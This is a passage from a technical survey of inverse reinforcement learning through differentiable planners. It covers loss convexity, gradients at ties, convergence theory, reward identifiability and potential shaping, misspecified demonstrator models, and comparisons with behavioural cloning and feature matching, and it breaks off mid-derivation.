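The loss on the expert's first move peaks at a grass weight of 2. A learner that starts just below 2 lowers the weight to zero, because B is the lowest-cost continuation there and a lower grass weight makes the first move look better. It ends up explaining that move by a route the expert didn't take. In this example, the rest of the demonstration prevents this. The expert's choice of A at the fork adds a loss of 4.02 at a grass weight of 0 and 0.02 at 4, and the total loss falls steadily as the weight rises. If the recording stopped before the fork, the learner could still settle at zero.

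A learner can also remove the concave part directly, by replacing $Q(x,u^*)$ with the cost of the route the expert drove from $x$. That cost is linear in the weights, so the new loss is convex. The new loss is never below the old one, and for the first move in the table it falls from 4.31 to 1.31 to 0.31. Ratliff and colleagues made the same kind of substitution in 2007 to keep a related regression problem convex. However, the learner then has to account for the expert's whole remaining route, including any sloppy driving near the end.

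### What a neural network changes

The margin loss is convex in the weights only because the cost of each route is linear in them. Suppose a very small network computes the grass weight as the product of two parameters, $ab$, with the road weight fixed at 1. The hinge loss on the original toy map is zero at $(a,b) = (1,5)$ and at $(-1,-5)$, but it is 8 halfway between them, at $(0,0)$. Both derivatives are zero at $(0,0)$, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. Starting from small random values avoids the problem in this example.

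The cost network that Wang and colleagues used ends in a ReLU, which keeps costs non-negative by replacing negative numbers with zero. If a cell's value is negative before the ReLU, its cost is zero and it passes no error back, even if the planner keeps crossing it by mistake. Only updates caused by other cells can then raise its cost. An exponential output, as in LEARCH, always has a non-zero derivative.

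Amos, Xu and Kolter (2017), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, make a network's output convex in its inputs by using convex, non-decreasing activation functions and forbidding negative weights between hidden layers. If the inputs describe a continuous plan and the dynamics are linear, a planner can't get stuck in a poor local minimum of such a cost. The restriction makes planning more reliable but not learning, because training the parameters is still a non-convex problem.

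Trajectory error can be non-convex even with a single weight and an easy planning problem. In the cyclist example with lane-centring weight $\theta$ and no limit, the plan is $1/(1+\theta)$ and the right weight is 3. At $\theta = 1$ the loss is 0.031 and its slope is −0.0625. At $\theta = 99$ the loss is slightly lower, 0.029, but the slope is only 0.000024, so a step size that suits $\theta = 1$ barely changes the weight at $\theta = 99$. Learning the logarithm of the weight reduces the ratio of the two slopes from about 2,600 to 26.

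Restarting from several random points is the usual remedy for local minima. In the linear-dynamics test of differentiable model predictive control described earlier, half of eight random starts failed, though that learner was learning the dynamics rather than the cost. If each start has an independent one-in-two chance of failing, three starts will all fail one time in eight. Each restart requires a full training run, and the learner needs held-out demonstrations to choose between the results.

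### What a program returns at a tie

When two routes have the same cost, the A\* search of Wang and colleagues keeps the one it found first, because it replaces a stored path only with one whose cost is strictly lower. The derivative then depends on the order in which the search visited the cells. On an open grid, many routes tie because they cross the same number of cells of each type. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, these ties don't change the gradient, because the tied routes have the same feature counts.

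Other ties need a more general definition of slope, because no flat surface through a peak stays below the function. The Clarke subgradients at a point are the limits of the ordinary gradients at nearby points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For a convex function, they are the ordinary subgradients. A point is stationary in this sense if zero is one of its Clarke subgradients. At the peak on the redrawn map, the slope is 0.73 on one side and −0.73 on the other, so every number from −0.73 to 0.73 is a Clarke subgradient. The peak is therefore stationary, although it is the worst point in its neighbourhood.

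Backpropagation through the planner can return a number that isn't a Clarke subgradient of the loss. Suppose two first moves each lead to their own fork, and both forks offer the same two routes, one with six road cells in total and the other with two road cells and two grass cells. The two moves always have equal costs-to-go, so the expert's move has probability one half whatever grass costs, and so the true derivative of the loss is zero. At a grass weight of 2, the routes tie at both forks. If the search keeps the road route at one fork and the grass route at the other, backpropagation returns 1 or −1.

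Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, developed a theory that allows for such answers. A conservative field $D$ assigns a set of vectors to each point, and for any reasonably regular path $w(t)$ through the space of weights it satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}L(w(t)) = v^\top \dot w(t) \qquad \text{for every } v \in D(w(t))$$

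at almost every time $t$. (The sets must also be non-empty, closed and bounded, and vary in a suitably continuous way.) In the example with two forks, the set can be $\{-1, 0, 1\}$ at a grass weight of 2 and $\{0\}$ everywhere else. A path either crosses the tie in an instant or stands still there, so the wrong values contribute nothing to the change in the loss. Bolte and Pauwels prove that a conservative field equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere, and that automatic differentiation produces such fields for a very broad class of programs.

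### What the convergence theorems promise

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, study training that steps along Clarke subgradients with random errors, such as those from using only some of the demonstrations at a time. They prove that, with probability one, the loss values converge and every point that the weights keep returning to is stationary. The theorem has four main conditions:

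- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The weights stay within some bounded region.
- The random errors average zero, and their variance is under control.
- The loss doesn't jump, and its graph consists of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way.

The action loss meets the last condition, even when a standard ReLU network computes the costs. Theorems that exclude downward-pointing kinks would not apply, because a minimum over routes has such kinks. The theorem doesn't cover route error, because route error changes in jumps. Bolte and Pauwels use conservative fields to prove that loss values also converge when automatic differentiation supplies the slopes.

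A stationary point can be far from the minimum. Davis and colleagues discuss the function $(1 - \max\{x, 0\})^2$, whose minimum is at 1. The function is flat for negative $x$, so training that starts at −1 stays there, which is consistent with the theorem.

Steps proportional to $1/t$ satisfy the step-size condition, but steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ shrink too slowly, and a fixed step doesn't shrink at all. Meeting the condition slows training. With steps of $0.1/t$, the step sizes over a million updates add up to only about 14 times the first step. Wang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and don't state a learning rate or a schedule. Adam at a fixed rate, as engineers often run it, violates the step-size condition, and its rescaled steps are no longer subgradients plus errors that average zero. The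 theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the outcome of such training, which may still work well.

### Costs that grow without limit

The weights may also fail to stay bounded. If the expert's action is strictly the cheapest in every recorded state, multiplying all costs by $k > 1$ leaves the plans unchanged but widens the gaps between actions. The loss for one step becomes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{u \ne u^*} \exp\big(-k\,[Q(x,u) - Q(x,u^*)]/\alpha\big)\Big)$$

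which falls towards zero as $k$ grows and never reaches a minimum. On the original toy map, with a temperature of 1:

| Weights (road, grass) | Plan | Probability of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | A | 72% | 0.327 |
| (2, 8) | A | 88% | 0.127 |
| (5, 20) | A | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The loss falls by 98% without any change in the robot's behaviour. The larger costs also make the learner more sensitive to mistakes in the demonstrations. At $(5, 20)$, a demonstration of route C produces a gradient on C's cost about 150 times as large as the gradient a demonstration of route A produces on A's cost.

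Growth of this kind may partly explain a result from the experiments on random grids. On the small maps, training the two cost parameters instead of setting them by hand reduced the validation loss from 1.10 to 0.66 but hardly raised the share of matched actions. Wang and colleagues don't report the two learned costs, so readers can't check this explanation.

An inconsistent expert limits the growth. For example, if the expert takes C in one out of ten demonstrations and A in the rest, the best multiple of $(1, 4)$ is about 2.2.

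A penalty on large weights also stops the growth, but it changes the ratios between costs as well as their scale. With the settings used earlier for maximum margin planning, the penalised optimum was $(0.1, 2.3)$, which makes grass cost 23 times as much as road, although any ratio above 3 is consistent with the demonstration. The penalty is also harder to apply to a neural network. The cost network of Wang and colleagues uses batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each convolution, so shrinking the convolution weights would hardly reduce the costs. The penalty would have to act on the costs themselves or on the scale parameters of the normalisation.

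Changing the temperature doesn't help on its own, because the policy depends only on the ratio of cost to temperature. Normalisation helps if it limits all the weights. Fixing the road weight at 1 isn't enough on the toy map, since the loss keeps falling as the grass weight grows. Requiring non-negative weights to add up to 1 keeps the loss above 0.40 at a temperature of 1. The learner can then fit the temperature on held-out demonstrations to represent how consistent the expert is. The temperature becomes another setting to tune, and normalising a neural network's output means dividing it by some total over the map, so each cell's cost depends on all the others.

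### Costs that shrink to zero

Losses without a margin have the opposite problem, since zero costs fit any demonstration. The learner can reduce the suboptimality loss just by shrinking the costs. For example, going from $(1, 2)$ to $(0.1, 0.2)$ cuts the loss by 90%, but the planner still returns the wrong route C. Penalising large weights, the usual remedy for growth, makes this worse because, without a margin, zero costs become the only minimum.

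The action loss discourages collapse to zero costs, because zero costs make all actions equally likely. With eight moves, the loss is then $\log 8$, or about 2.08. This protection weakens at low temperatures, because as $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\alpha L$ approaches $Q(x,u^*) - \min_u Q(x,u)$, which is again a loss without a margin.

Ratliff and colleagues tested margins on handwritten words, where a sequence of letters takes the place of a route. They trained on 600 examples and tested on 5,500, with ten different splits and the same step sizes and weight penalty for each loss. The margin that grew with the number of wrong letters generalised best. A fixed margin came second, and the loss without a margin overfitted quickly. This is reasonable evidence for a scaled margin, but the test measured prediction errors, not whether the weights were collapsing. A drawback of using a margin is that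 the designer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, which sets the scale of the learned costs.

### Terrain that no route crosses

With eight possible moves, one update through A\* uses at most eight best routes. On a map of 100 by 100 cells, eight routes of 100 moves cover at most 1% of the costs. The other costs change only if they share parameters with those on the routes.

This makes costs that are too low much easier to correct than costs that are too high. Suppose we add a route D to the toy map, with three road cells and one sand cell, and start sand at a weight of 1. At $(1, 2)$ D costs 4, so the planner takes it and training raises the cost of sand. If sand starts at 10 instead, D costs 13 and the planner never returns it. The Boltzmann policy gives D a probability of about 0.02%, and the resulting tiny update raises the cost of sand even further. A cost that is too high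 may therefore persist until an expert drives over that terrain. Starting with low costs everywhere reduces this risk, but training takes more rounds because the planner tries one bad route after another.

Wang and colleagues rely on their network to extend corrections made in one place to others. It applies the same filters everywhere, which they say gives regions of the same class the same cost. But each cell's cost also depends on its surroundings, so the network can give different costs to different stretches of road. This may be what happened in the driving example, where the road behind the car had a higher cost than the pavement. A route that starts by going backwards uses the road behind the car, and the expert rarely goes that way, so updates tend to raise that road's cost and seldom lower it.

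Smoothing the planner with a soft minimum spreads the error over more routes, but it biases the values and usually requires computing them for the whole map. Wang and colleagues compared the soft minimum with the hard one on an open grid with known costs. The soft values were all negative and very different from the hard ones, but the differences in value between actions were similar, and both policies led to the goal along sensible paths. The comparison doesn't show which one learns unknown costs better. The test with limited acceleration described earlier supports smoothing more directly, because smoothing let training reach the best weight from two distant starting points.

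### When the planner returns the wrong route

Every update compares the expert's route with the planner's, so a poor planner can reverse the update's direction. On the toy map at weights $(1, 2)$, the lowest-cost route is C, and the update should lower the road weight and raise the grass weight. Suppose an approximate planner instead returns a wandering route of nine road cells. This route has three more road cells than the expert's, so a step of 0.1 raises the road weight to 1.3. The expert's route, A, then costs 7.8 and C costs 5.9, so the expert's route is now 1.9 above the lowest cost, up from 1.

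For planners with a guaranteed accuracy, the damage has a limit. If the returned route $\tilde\mu$ costs at most $1+\epsilon$ times the minimum, then for any other costs $c'$,

$$\min_\mu c'^\top\mu \;\le\; c'^\top\tilde\mu \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\min_\mu c^\top\mu + \tilde\mu^\top(c' - c)$$

The route's counts therefore work as a slope for the minimum cost, with an error of at most $\epsilon$ times that cost. This is a version of the near-subgradient property that Ratliff and colleagues proved for approximate planners. Their separate result for online learning allows errors of up to a fraction $\gamma$ of the current objective, but raises the bound on long-run loss by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, an 11% increase for $\gamma = 0.1$. The planner's error can exceed that fraction because it scales with the cost of the whole route. At 5% accuracy, the error can be 5 on a route that costs 100, even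 when the objective has fallen below 1.

The first A\* system had a milder version of this problem because it accepted upper bounds on some costs-to-go. If the search on the toy map estimated the cost of route C as 8 instead of 5, the system would calculate the probability of the expert's action as 47% instead of 21%, and the learner would change the costs less. The later version avoids this by searching for longer, but the two versions also differ in their maps and tests, so the published results don't isolate the benefit of the longer search.

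Continuous planners often find only a local optimum, which depends on where they start. Starting each search from the previous plan or the expert's plan saves time and makes training more stable, but it can hide a bad cost function. Suppose a car can either overtake a cyclist or wait behind, and the learned cost function wrongly gives waiting the lower cost. A planner that starts from the expert's overtaking manoeuvre may stay near it, so the imitation loss is almost zero. On the road, the planner has no expert plan to start from, and the car waits. Running the planner from several starting points and keeping the lowest-cost plan would expose the error, but it multiplies the planning time. Running this check only on held-out demonstrations takes less computation.

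## What the learned cost says about the demonstrator's aims

Even if training avoids all these problems and the robot drives exactly as the expert does, the learned costs may differ from the expert's own. This matters to someone who wants to know what the expert cares about, though it may not matter to an engineer who only wants the robot to drive like the expert. The field has had both goals from the start. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the two motives that Ng and Russell gave in 2000, which were modelling how people and animals learn and building an agent that behaves successfully in a particular domain. Maximum margin planning serves the second, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that Ratliff and colleagues explicitly did not try to estimate the true reward.

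### A change in costs that behaviour cannot reveal

Give every state $x$ an arbitrary number $\phi(x)$, with zero at the goal, and change the cost of every move to

$$c'(x,u) = c(x,u) + \phi(x) - \phi(f(x,u))$$

Each move subtracts the number of the state it leads to, and the next move adds it back. Along a whole route everything cancels except the number of the first state, so

$$Q'(x,u) = Q(x,u) + \phi(x)$$

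The cost-to-go of every action in state $x$ shifts by the same amount, $\phi(x)$. In the Boltzmann policy, the factor $\exp(-\phi(x)/\alpha)$ then multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The policy and the likelihood of any demonstration stay the same. Researchers call this change potential shaping.

The choice at point e of the textbook map gives a quick check. Let $\phi$ be 3 at e and 4 at f.

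| | Original costs | Shaped costs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct move from e to the goal | 8 | 11 |
| Move from e to f | 2 | 1 |
| Rest of the route from f | 5 | 9 |
| Cost-to-go at e, direct and detour | 8 and 7 | 11 and 10 |
| Probability of the detour (temperature 1) | 73% | 73% |

The direct move is four times as bad as the move to f under the original costs and 11 times as bad under the shaped ones. No number of demonstrations by this expert on this map would show which ratio is right.

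A more extreme choice sets $\phi(x)$ to minus the lowest cost-to-go from $x$. The detour at e then costs 0, and the direct move costs 1 because its total cost is 1 more than that of the best option. A planner that looks only one move ahead would do well with such costs, but they describe what the expert does in each place without explaining why. If $\phi$ falls with distance from the goal, shaping makes moves away from the goal cost more. The simulated car that gave the road behind it a higher cost than the pavement may have learned a cost like this.

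### How much the demonstrations leave open

Cao and colleagues worked out the full set of costs that fit a given policy. Their expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a discount factor $\gamma$. For deterministic dynamics, their result says that every cost function consistent with a policy $\pi$ has the form

$$c(x,u) = -\alpha\log\pi(u \mid x) + V(x) - \gamma V(f(x,u))$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state. A count of unknowns explains why. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ costs, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. On a map of 100 by 100 cells with eight moves, a perfect record of the expert's policy leaves 10,000 of the 80,000 unknowns unsettled.

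Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the ordinary Boltzmann policy leaves the same ambiguity. They also consider rewards that depend on the state a move leads to. The data then can't determine how a move's average reward divides among its possible outcomes.

An expert who never makes mistakes reveals much less, because the choices show only which action has the lowest cost, not by how much. On the toy map, a driver who always takes route A leaves a wide range of weights possible. But suppose a driver with a known temperature of 1 takes A, B and C on 72.1%, 1.3% and 26.5% of trips. The ratios of these probabilities imply that, compared with A, C costs 1 more and B costs 4 more. The only weights that satisfy both conditions are $(1, 4)$.

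The answer is unique here because two weights can't give every state an arbitrary cost. Restricting the cost function to a few features can therefore remove the ambiguity, as long as the expert's real costs fit the restriction. If the expert also dislikes a particular junction for reasons the features omit, training will adjust the weights for road or grass to account for that dislike.

### Data that narrow the set

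Observing the same preferences under different conditions also helps. Suppose a second driver has the original costs but gives each move half the weight of the one before, and that the last 5 of the detour's cost comes from a single move. The detour then has a cost-to-go of 4.5, which is 3.5 below the direct move, and this driver takes it 97.1% of the time. Under the shaped costs, the gap would be 5.5 and the probability 99.6%, so enough data from the second driver would rule those costs out. The gap is 1 for the first driver and 3.5 for the second. The difference of 2.5 is half the cost of the last move, so that move must cost 5.

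Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two experts who share a reward but differ in discount factor or dynamics identify it up to an added constant, provided that the two settings differ enough. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they don't differ enough if shaping with one set of numbers in the first setting and another set in the second produces the same changed reward, because neither expert's behavior then reveals the change. Settings that differ only slightly may pass this test but still be of little use, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward.

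The leftover constant is harmless in a task that never ends, since it is added at every step whatever the agent does. In route planning, adding 1 to the cost of every move favours routes with fewer moves, so the learner also needs a known reference cost, such as zero for staying at the goal.

A learner that can choose the expert's environments needs few of them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give an algorithm for which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. The algorithm assumes the learner can put the expert in any environment, which is hard to arrange for a human driver, but the paper also treats a learner with a restricted choice. Outside knowledge about the reward can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites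 a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that the reward is fully determined if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. This condition supplies one equation per state, which is the number that the expert's policy leaves missing.

### When equivalent costs lead to different plans

Shaped costs still give the same plan as the original costs after some changes to the world. If a road closes, the shaping terms still cancel along every remaining route. The plans also match if the robot has to reach a new destination, because the costs of all routes there shift by the same amount.

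The original and shaped costs can lead to different choices when an action starts to lead somewhere else. Suppose roadworks at e divert the turn towards f so that it leads to a point g instead, where $\phi$ is zero and the rest of the route costs 7. With the original costs, turning costs $2 + 7 = 9$ and going straight costs 8, so the robot should go straight. With the shaped costs, the turn itself still costs 1 and going straight still costs 11, so the robot compares $1 + 7 = 8$ with 11 and turns.

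The cost function could instead depend on the state, the action and where the move leads. The learner could then apply the shaping correctly to the new move, and the numbers would cancel again. But no demonstration contains a move from e to g, so the data don't constrain its cost. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this kind, a function can fit the training data perfectly and still have any average value wherever the dynamics have changed. To extend its costs to such moves, a learner has to assume something about them, for example that similar terrain has similar costs.

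*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations as a separate problem. One existing approach picks the behaviour with the best worst-case performance across those rewards. Another averages over the rewards using a prior, but the paper argues that the most popular prior favours some expert policies before any data are observed, and proposes priors without this bias.

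### When the expert plans differently

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner has a correct model of how the expert turns costs into actions. But people make systematic mistakes, and if the learner models these incorrectly, the learned cost represents them as preferences.

Suppose the last stretch of the detour costs a driver 7 instead of 5. The detour now costs 9 in total, so going straight, which costs 8, is better. But this driver counts later costs at half their value, so the detour seems to cost $2 + 3.5 = 5.5$. With a temperature of 1, the driver takes the detour 92% of the time. A learner that is given the other two costs but models no discounting can match this rate only if the detour costs 2.5 less than going straight. It therefore sets the cost of the last stretch to 3.5, half the true value, and more demonstrations only bring the estimate closer to 3.5.

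*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory of such errors. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong behaviour model almost always produces a wrong reward. With unlimited data, the Boltzmann model still leads to the right optimal policies, but only if the person takes optimal actions more often than any others, which the driver above doesn't do. For continuous actions, Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward parameters. This is a worst case, and typical small errors may do less damage.

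An obvious remedy is to learn the person's planning algorithm from the data too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this can't work without further assumptions. They treat a planner as any function that turns a reward into a policy, and ask which pairs of planner and reward reproduce what the person does. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs the observed policy. On the toy map, at least three explanations fit a driver who takes route A:

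- The driver minimises cost, with weights of $(1, 4)$.
- The driver maximises cost, with weights of $(-1, -4)$.
- The driver has no preferences and takes route A out of habit.

New maps don't establish the demonstrator's aims, since a cost maximiser with reversed costs behaves the same as a cost minimiser on every map. Changing the environment could at least expose potential shaping. The ambiguity matters because, whatever policy a learner adopts, some reward that fits the observations gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

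Preferring simple explanations does not reliably rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding a short step that runs the planner on the reward turns any such program into a description of the policy, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The "habit" explanation adds only a few lines to a description of the policy, so it is close to the minimum length. The reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the original.

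Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This step is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. The theorem about unrestricted planners needs neither the conjecture nor that assumption, but it leaves open how much a few modest assumptions would achieve. Because people routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply.

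### Learning the bias through a differentiable planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a value iteration network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, biases included, and then backpropagated through it to find the reward.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. A move sometimes failed and sent the agent sideways. One agent planned optimally, and five had biases:

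- The naive agent overvalued immediate rewards without foreseeing that it would, so a small reward on the way could tempt it to stop.
- The sophisticated agent had the same weakness but foresaw it, and took a longer and riskier path around the temptation.
- The myopic agent planned only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident agent underestimated the chance of slipping and walked close to penalties.
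- The underconfident agent overestimated that chance and made needless detours.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, making 12 demonstrators in all. The learner received each agent's complete policy on 8,000 grids.

Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that an agent plans the same way on similar grids. With that assumption alone, the planner and the reward could still both have the wrong sign, so the researchers tried two ways to prevent this.

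Algorithm 1 assumes that the learner knows the rewards for some tasks. It trains the network to map each reward to the agent's policy on 7,000 grids where the rewards are known. It then freezes the network and uses gradient descent to adjust the rewards on the other 1,000 grids until the network's output matches the agent's policy there.

Algorithm 2 assumes instead that the agent is close to optimal, and takes three steps:

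1. It trains the network on 7,000 simulated examples of optimal planning.
2. It holds the network fixed and infers a first set of rewards from the 8,000 real policies.
3. It adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit those policies better.

Two baselines trained the same network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann agents and never adapted it to the real demonstrator. Another test replaced the network with exact value iteration, made differentiable with a soft maximum. To score each method, the researchers planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured the true reward collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the results over the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

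| Method | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal agent | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann agent | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (agent near optimal) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact soft value iteration | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. The gains were clearest for the noisy naive and sophisticated agents, where Algorithm 1 scored over 98% and the Boltzmann assumption about 76%. For agents without noise, learning the bias was no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because most of these agents eventually reach the best square, and a learner can score well just by knowing which square that is.

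They nevertheless concluded that the loss from using a neural network as the planner far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They cite the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner scored 98.1% and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%. (They put Algorithm 2 at 86.2%, but their full results list that figure for a variant that alternates between network and rewards, and 88.5% for the joint version.) For the other noise-free agents, the exact planner also led Algorithm 1, by about nine points on average.

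The conclusion is too strong for the noisy agents. The exact planner, which was not adapted to their noise, scored 44 points less than Algorithm 1 on them. An exact planner with the right noise model might have beaten both, but Shah and colleagues didn't report one. Their results support the narrower claim that a network planner scores about ten points lower than an exact planner when the exact planner's model is roughly right, and can score much higher when that model is badly wrong. Some of the ten-point loss may come from running only ten rounds of value iteration, which is too few for distant squares.

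The starting point mattered even more than the planner. When the researchers skipped the first two steps of Algorithm 2, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. This figure was the same for every demonstrator, which suggests that the rewards hardly depended on the demonstrations. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the agents would do on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, even though it had learned almost nothing about what they wanted. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the full Algorithm 2 and 25.7% for exact value iteration. All these figures are lowered by the fact that several actions are often equally good.

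### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Schwarzer and colleagues reran the grid benchmark using the original code for the earlier methods, with 30 trials instead of 10. They added a method that trains an ordinary image network on 5,000 policies with known rewards to map a policy directly to a reward, without learning a planner. It scored close to the maximum and matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all 12 kinds of demonstrator.

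This suggests that the policies contained enough information to find good rewards and that Algorithm 1 did not extract all of it. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to the two-stage design, which first approximates the planner and then has to invert the approximation. But they describe no comparison with an exact planner, so the central finding of 2019 appears not to have been retested. The demonstrators were also simulated again.

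They tested their method on a simulated robot arm as well as on grids. It inferred rewards for picking up an object and placing it at a target from gestures that only reached towards the target. Policies trained on these rewards scored 0.82 on a measure of how close the object came to the target. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored zero or less. The method needs many tasks with known rewards, and the people or robots it later observes must behave like those in its training data. Where the reward labels didn't cover the states that a policy explored, the policy sometimes exploited errors in the learned reward.

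Other recent work also relaxes assumptions about the demonstrator. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who overlook some features of a task. In demonstrations, a driver who doesn't notice grass looks the same as one who doesn't mind driving on it, so the robot asks for more demonstrations with attention directed to the neglected features. It models the original and new demonstrations with separate levels of rationality for each feature. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps a set of feasible rewards instead of choosing one. Neither paper repeats the 2019 comparison.

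### Does the cost have to be right?

An engineer might reply that a cost function is a means to good driving, and that its resemblance to anyone's preferences doesn't matter. There is a sound argument for this when the setting stays the same. If the expert's true cost is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights $w^*$, and the learner's route has the same feature counts as the expert's, then

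$$w^{*\top} F\mu = w^{*\top} F\mu_E$$

whatever $w^*$ is. The learner does exactly as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, without knowing what they are. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar verdict: most of the ambiguity in reward data is harmless if the robot only has to plan optimally in the environment where it learned.

The argument fails on a new map. The weights $(1, 4)$ and $(0.1, 2.3)$ both give route A the lowest cost on the toy map. Suppose the next map offers one route of 12 road cells and another of four road cells and one grass cell. The first weights give costs of 12 and 8, so the robot crosses the grass. The second weights give 1.2 and 2.7, so it stays on the road. If the expert's weights are $(1, 4)$, a robot using the second weights takes a route whose true cost is 50% above the minimum, even though it matched the demonstration perfectly.

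More varied training maps, as in the Warcraft experiment, reduce this risk because each new choice between kinds of terrain narrows the range of cost ratios that fit the demonstrations. So the engineer's reply is fairly strong when new settings resemble the training settings and the planner stays the same, but much weaker when the planner was learned along with the costs. The 2019 network passed a test of its behaviour with the walls moved, yet its rewards were useless to any other planner. Using the learned costs in a separate, trusted planner on new maps would have revealed this.

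A learner that never needs to replan may not need a cost. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a version of their network to predict the right actions directly. It did about as well as the version that inferred rewards, and better with little data. They point out that the action-predicting version's policy would become wrong if the dynamics changed, whereas the robot could retrain on the learned reward. They didn't test this.

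## How the method compares with other ways of learning rewards

The action-predicting network of Schwarzer and colleagues is an example of behavioural cloning. The usual loss, summed over the demonstrated state-action pairs, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,u)} \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)$$

Wang and colleagues minimise the same loss as behavioural cloning, but they compute the action probabilities from a planner's costs-to-go. A cloned policy gets these probabilities directly from a network, so ordinary backpropagation gives the whole gradient, and the learner needs neither a planner nor a model of the world.

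When the robot acts on the policy, small errors take it into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) cites a result by Ross and Bagnell that the excess cost grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of steps. The next-action classifier of 2006, which usually picked the right cell but drove poor routes, had this problem. Gammelli and colleagues describe a standard remedy called DAgger. The robot drives with its current policy, the expert gives the right action for each state the robot reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. This works well, but the expert has to stay available throughout training.

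A cloned policy also has no guidance for places the expert never visited. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* adds that in a changed environment, the policy may break constraints that did not exist during the demonstrations. A policy must also specify an action in every state for every goal, while a cost function needs only one number per move. On a map of 100 by 100 cells with eight moves from each cell, a table of costs has 80,000 entries and a table of policies for all goals has 800 million.

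### Matching features, then maximising entropy

Feature matching, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004, looks for a policy with the same average feature totals as the expert's. Let $f_E$ be the expert's totals and $f_j$ those of the learner's $j$-th plan. In each round the learner solves

$$\max_{\|w\|\le 1,\;t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top f_E \le w^\top f_j - t \;\text{ for every earlier plan } j$$

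which finds the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of all the plans so far. It then plans with those weights, adds the new plan to the list, and stops when $t$ is close to zero. An approximate match is enough: if the totals differ by at most $\epsilon$, so do the true costs, for any true weights of length at most 1.

On the toy map, suppose the first plan is route C and weights can't be negative. The best weights are then $(0, 1)$, and with them the planner returns route A, the expert's own route. No weights can make the expert's route score better than itself, so $t$ drops to zero and the algorithm stops. It has reproduced the expert's behaviour, but its weights assign no cost to any amount of road driving. The method never differentiates the planner, and its guarantee covers the policy but not the weights.

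An expert who varies between routes complicates this. No single route on the toy map matches a driver who takes A on nine trips out of ten and C on the other, and on a larger map many mixtures of routes have the same average features. Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond the match. It gives each route a probability that falls exponentially with its cost:

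$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-c^\top\mu_\tau/\alpha)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau}\exp(-c^\top\mu_\tau/\alpha)$$

The loss for one demonstration is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$L = \frac{c^\top\mu_E}{\alpha} + \log Z$$

The first term has derivative $\mu_E/\alpha$ with respect to the costs. For the second,

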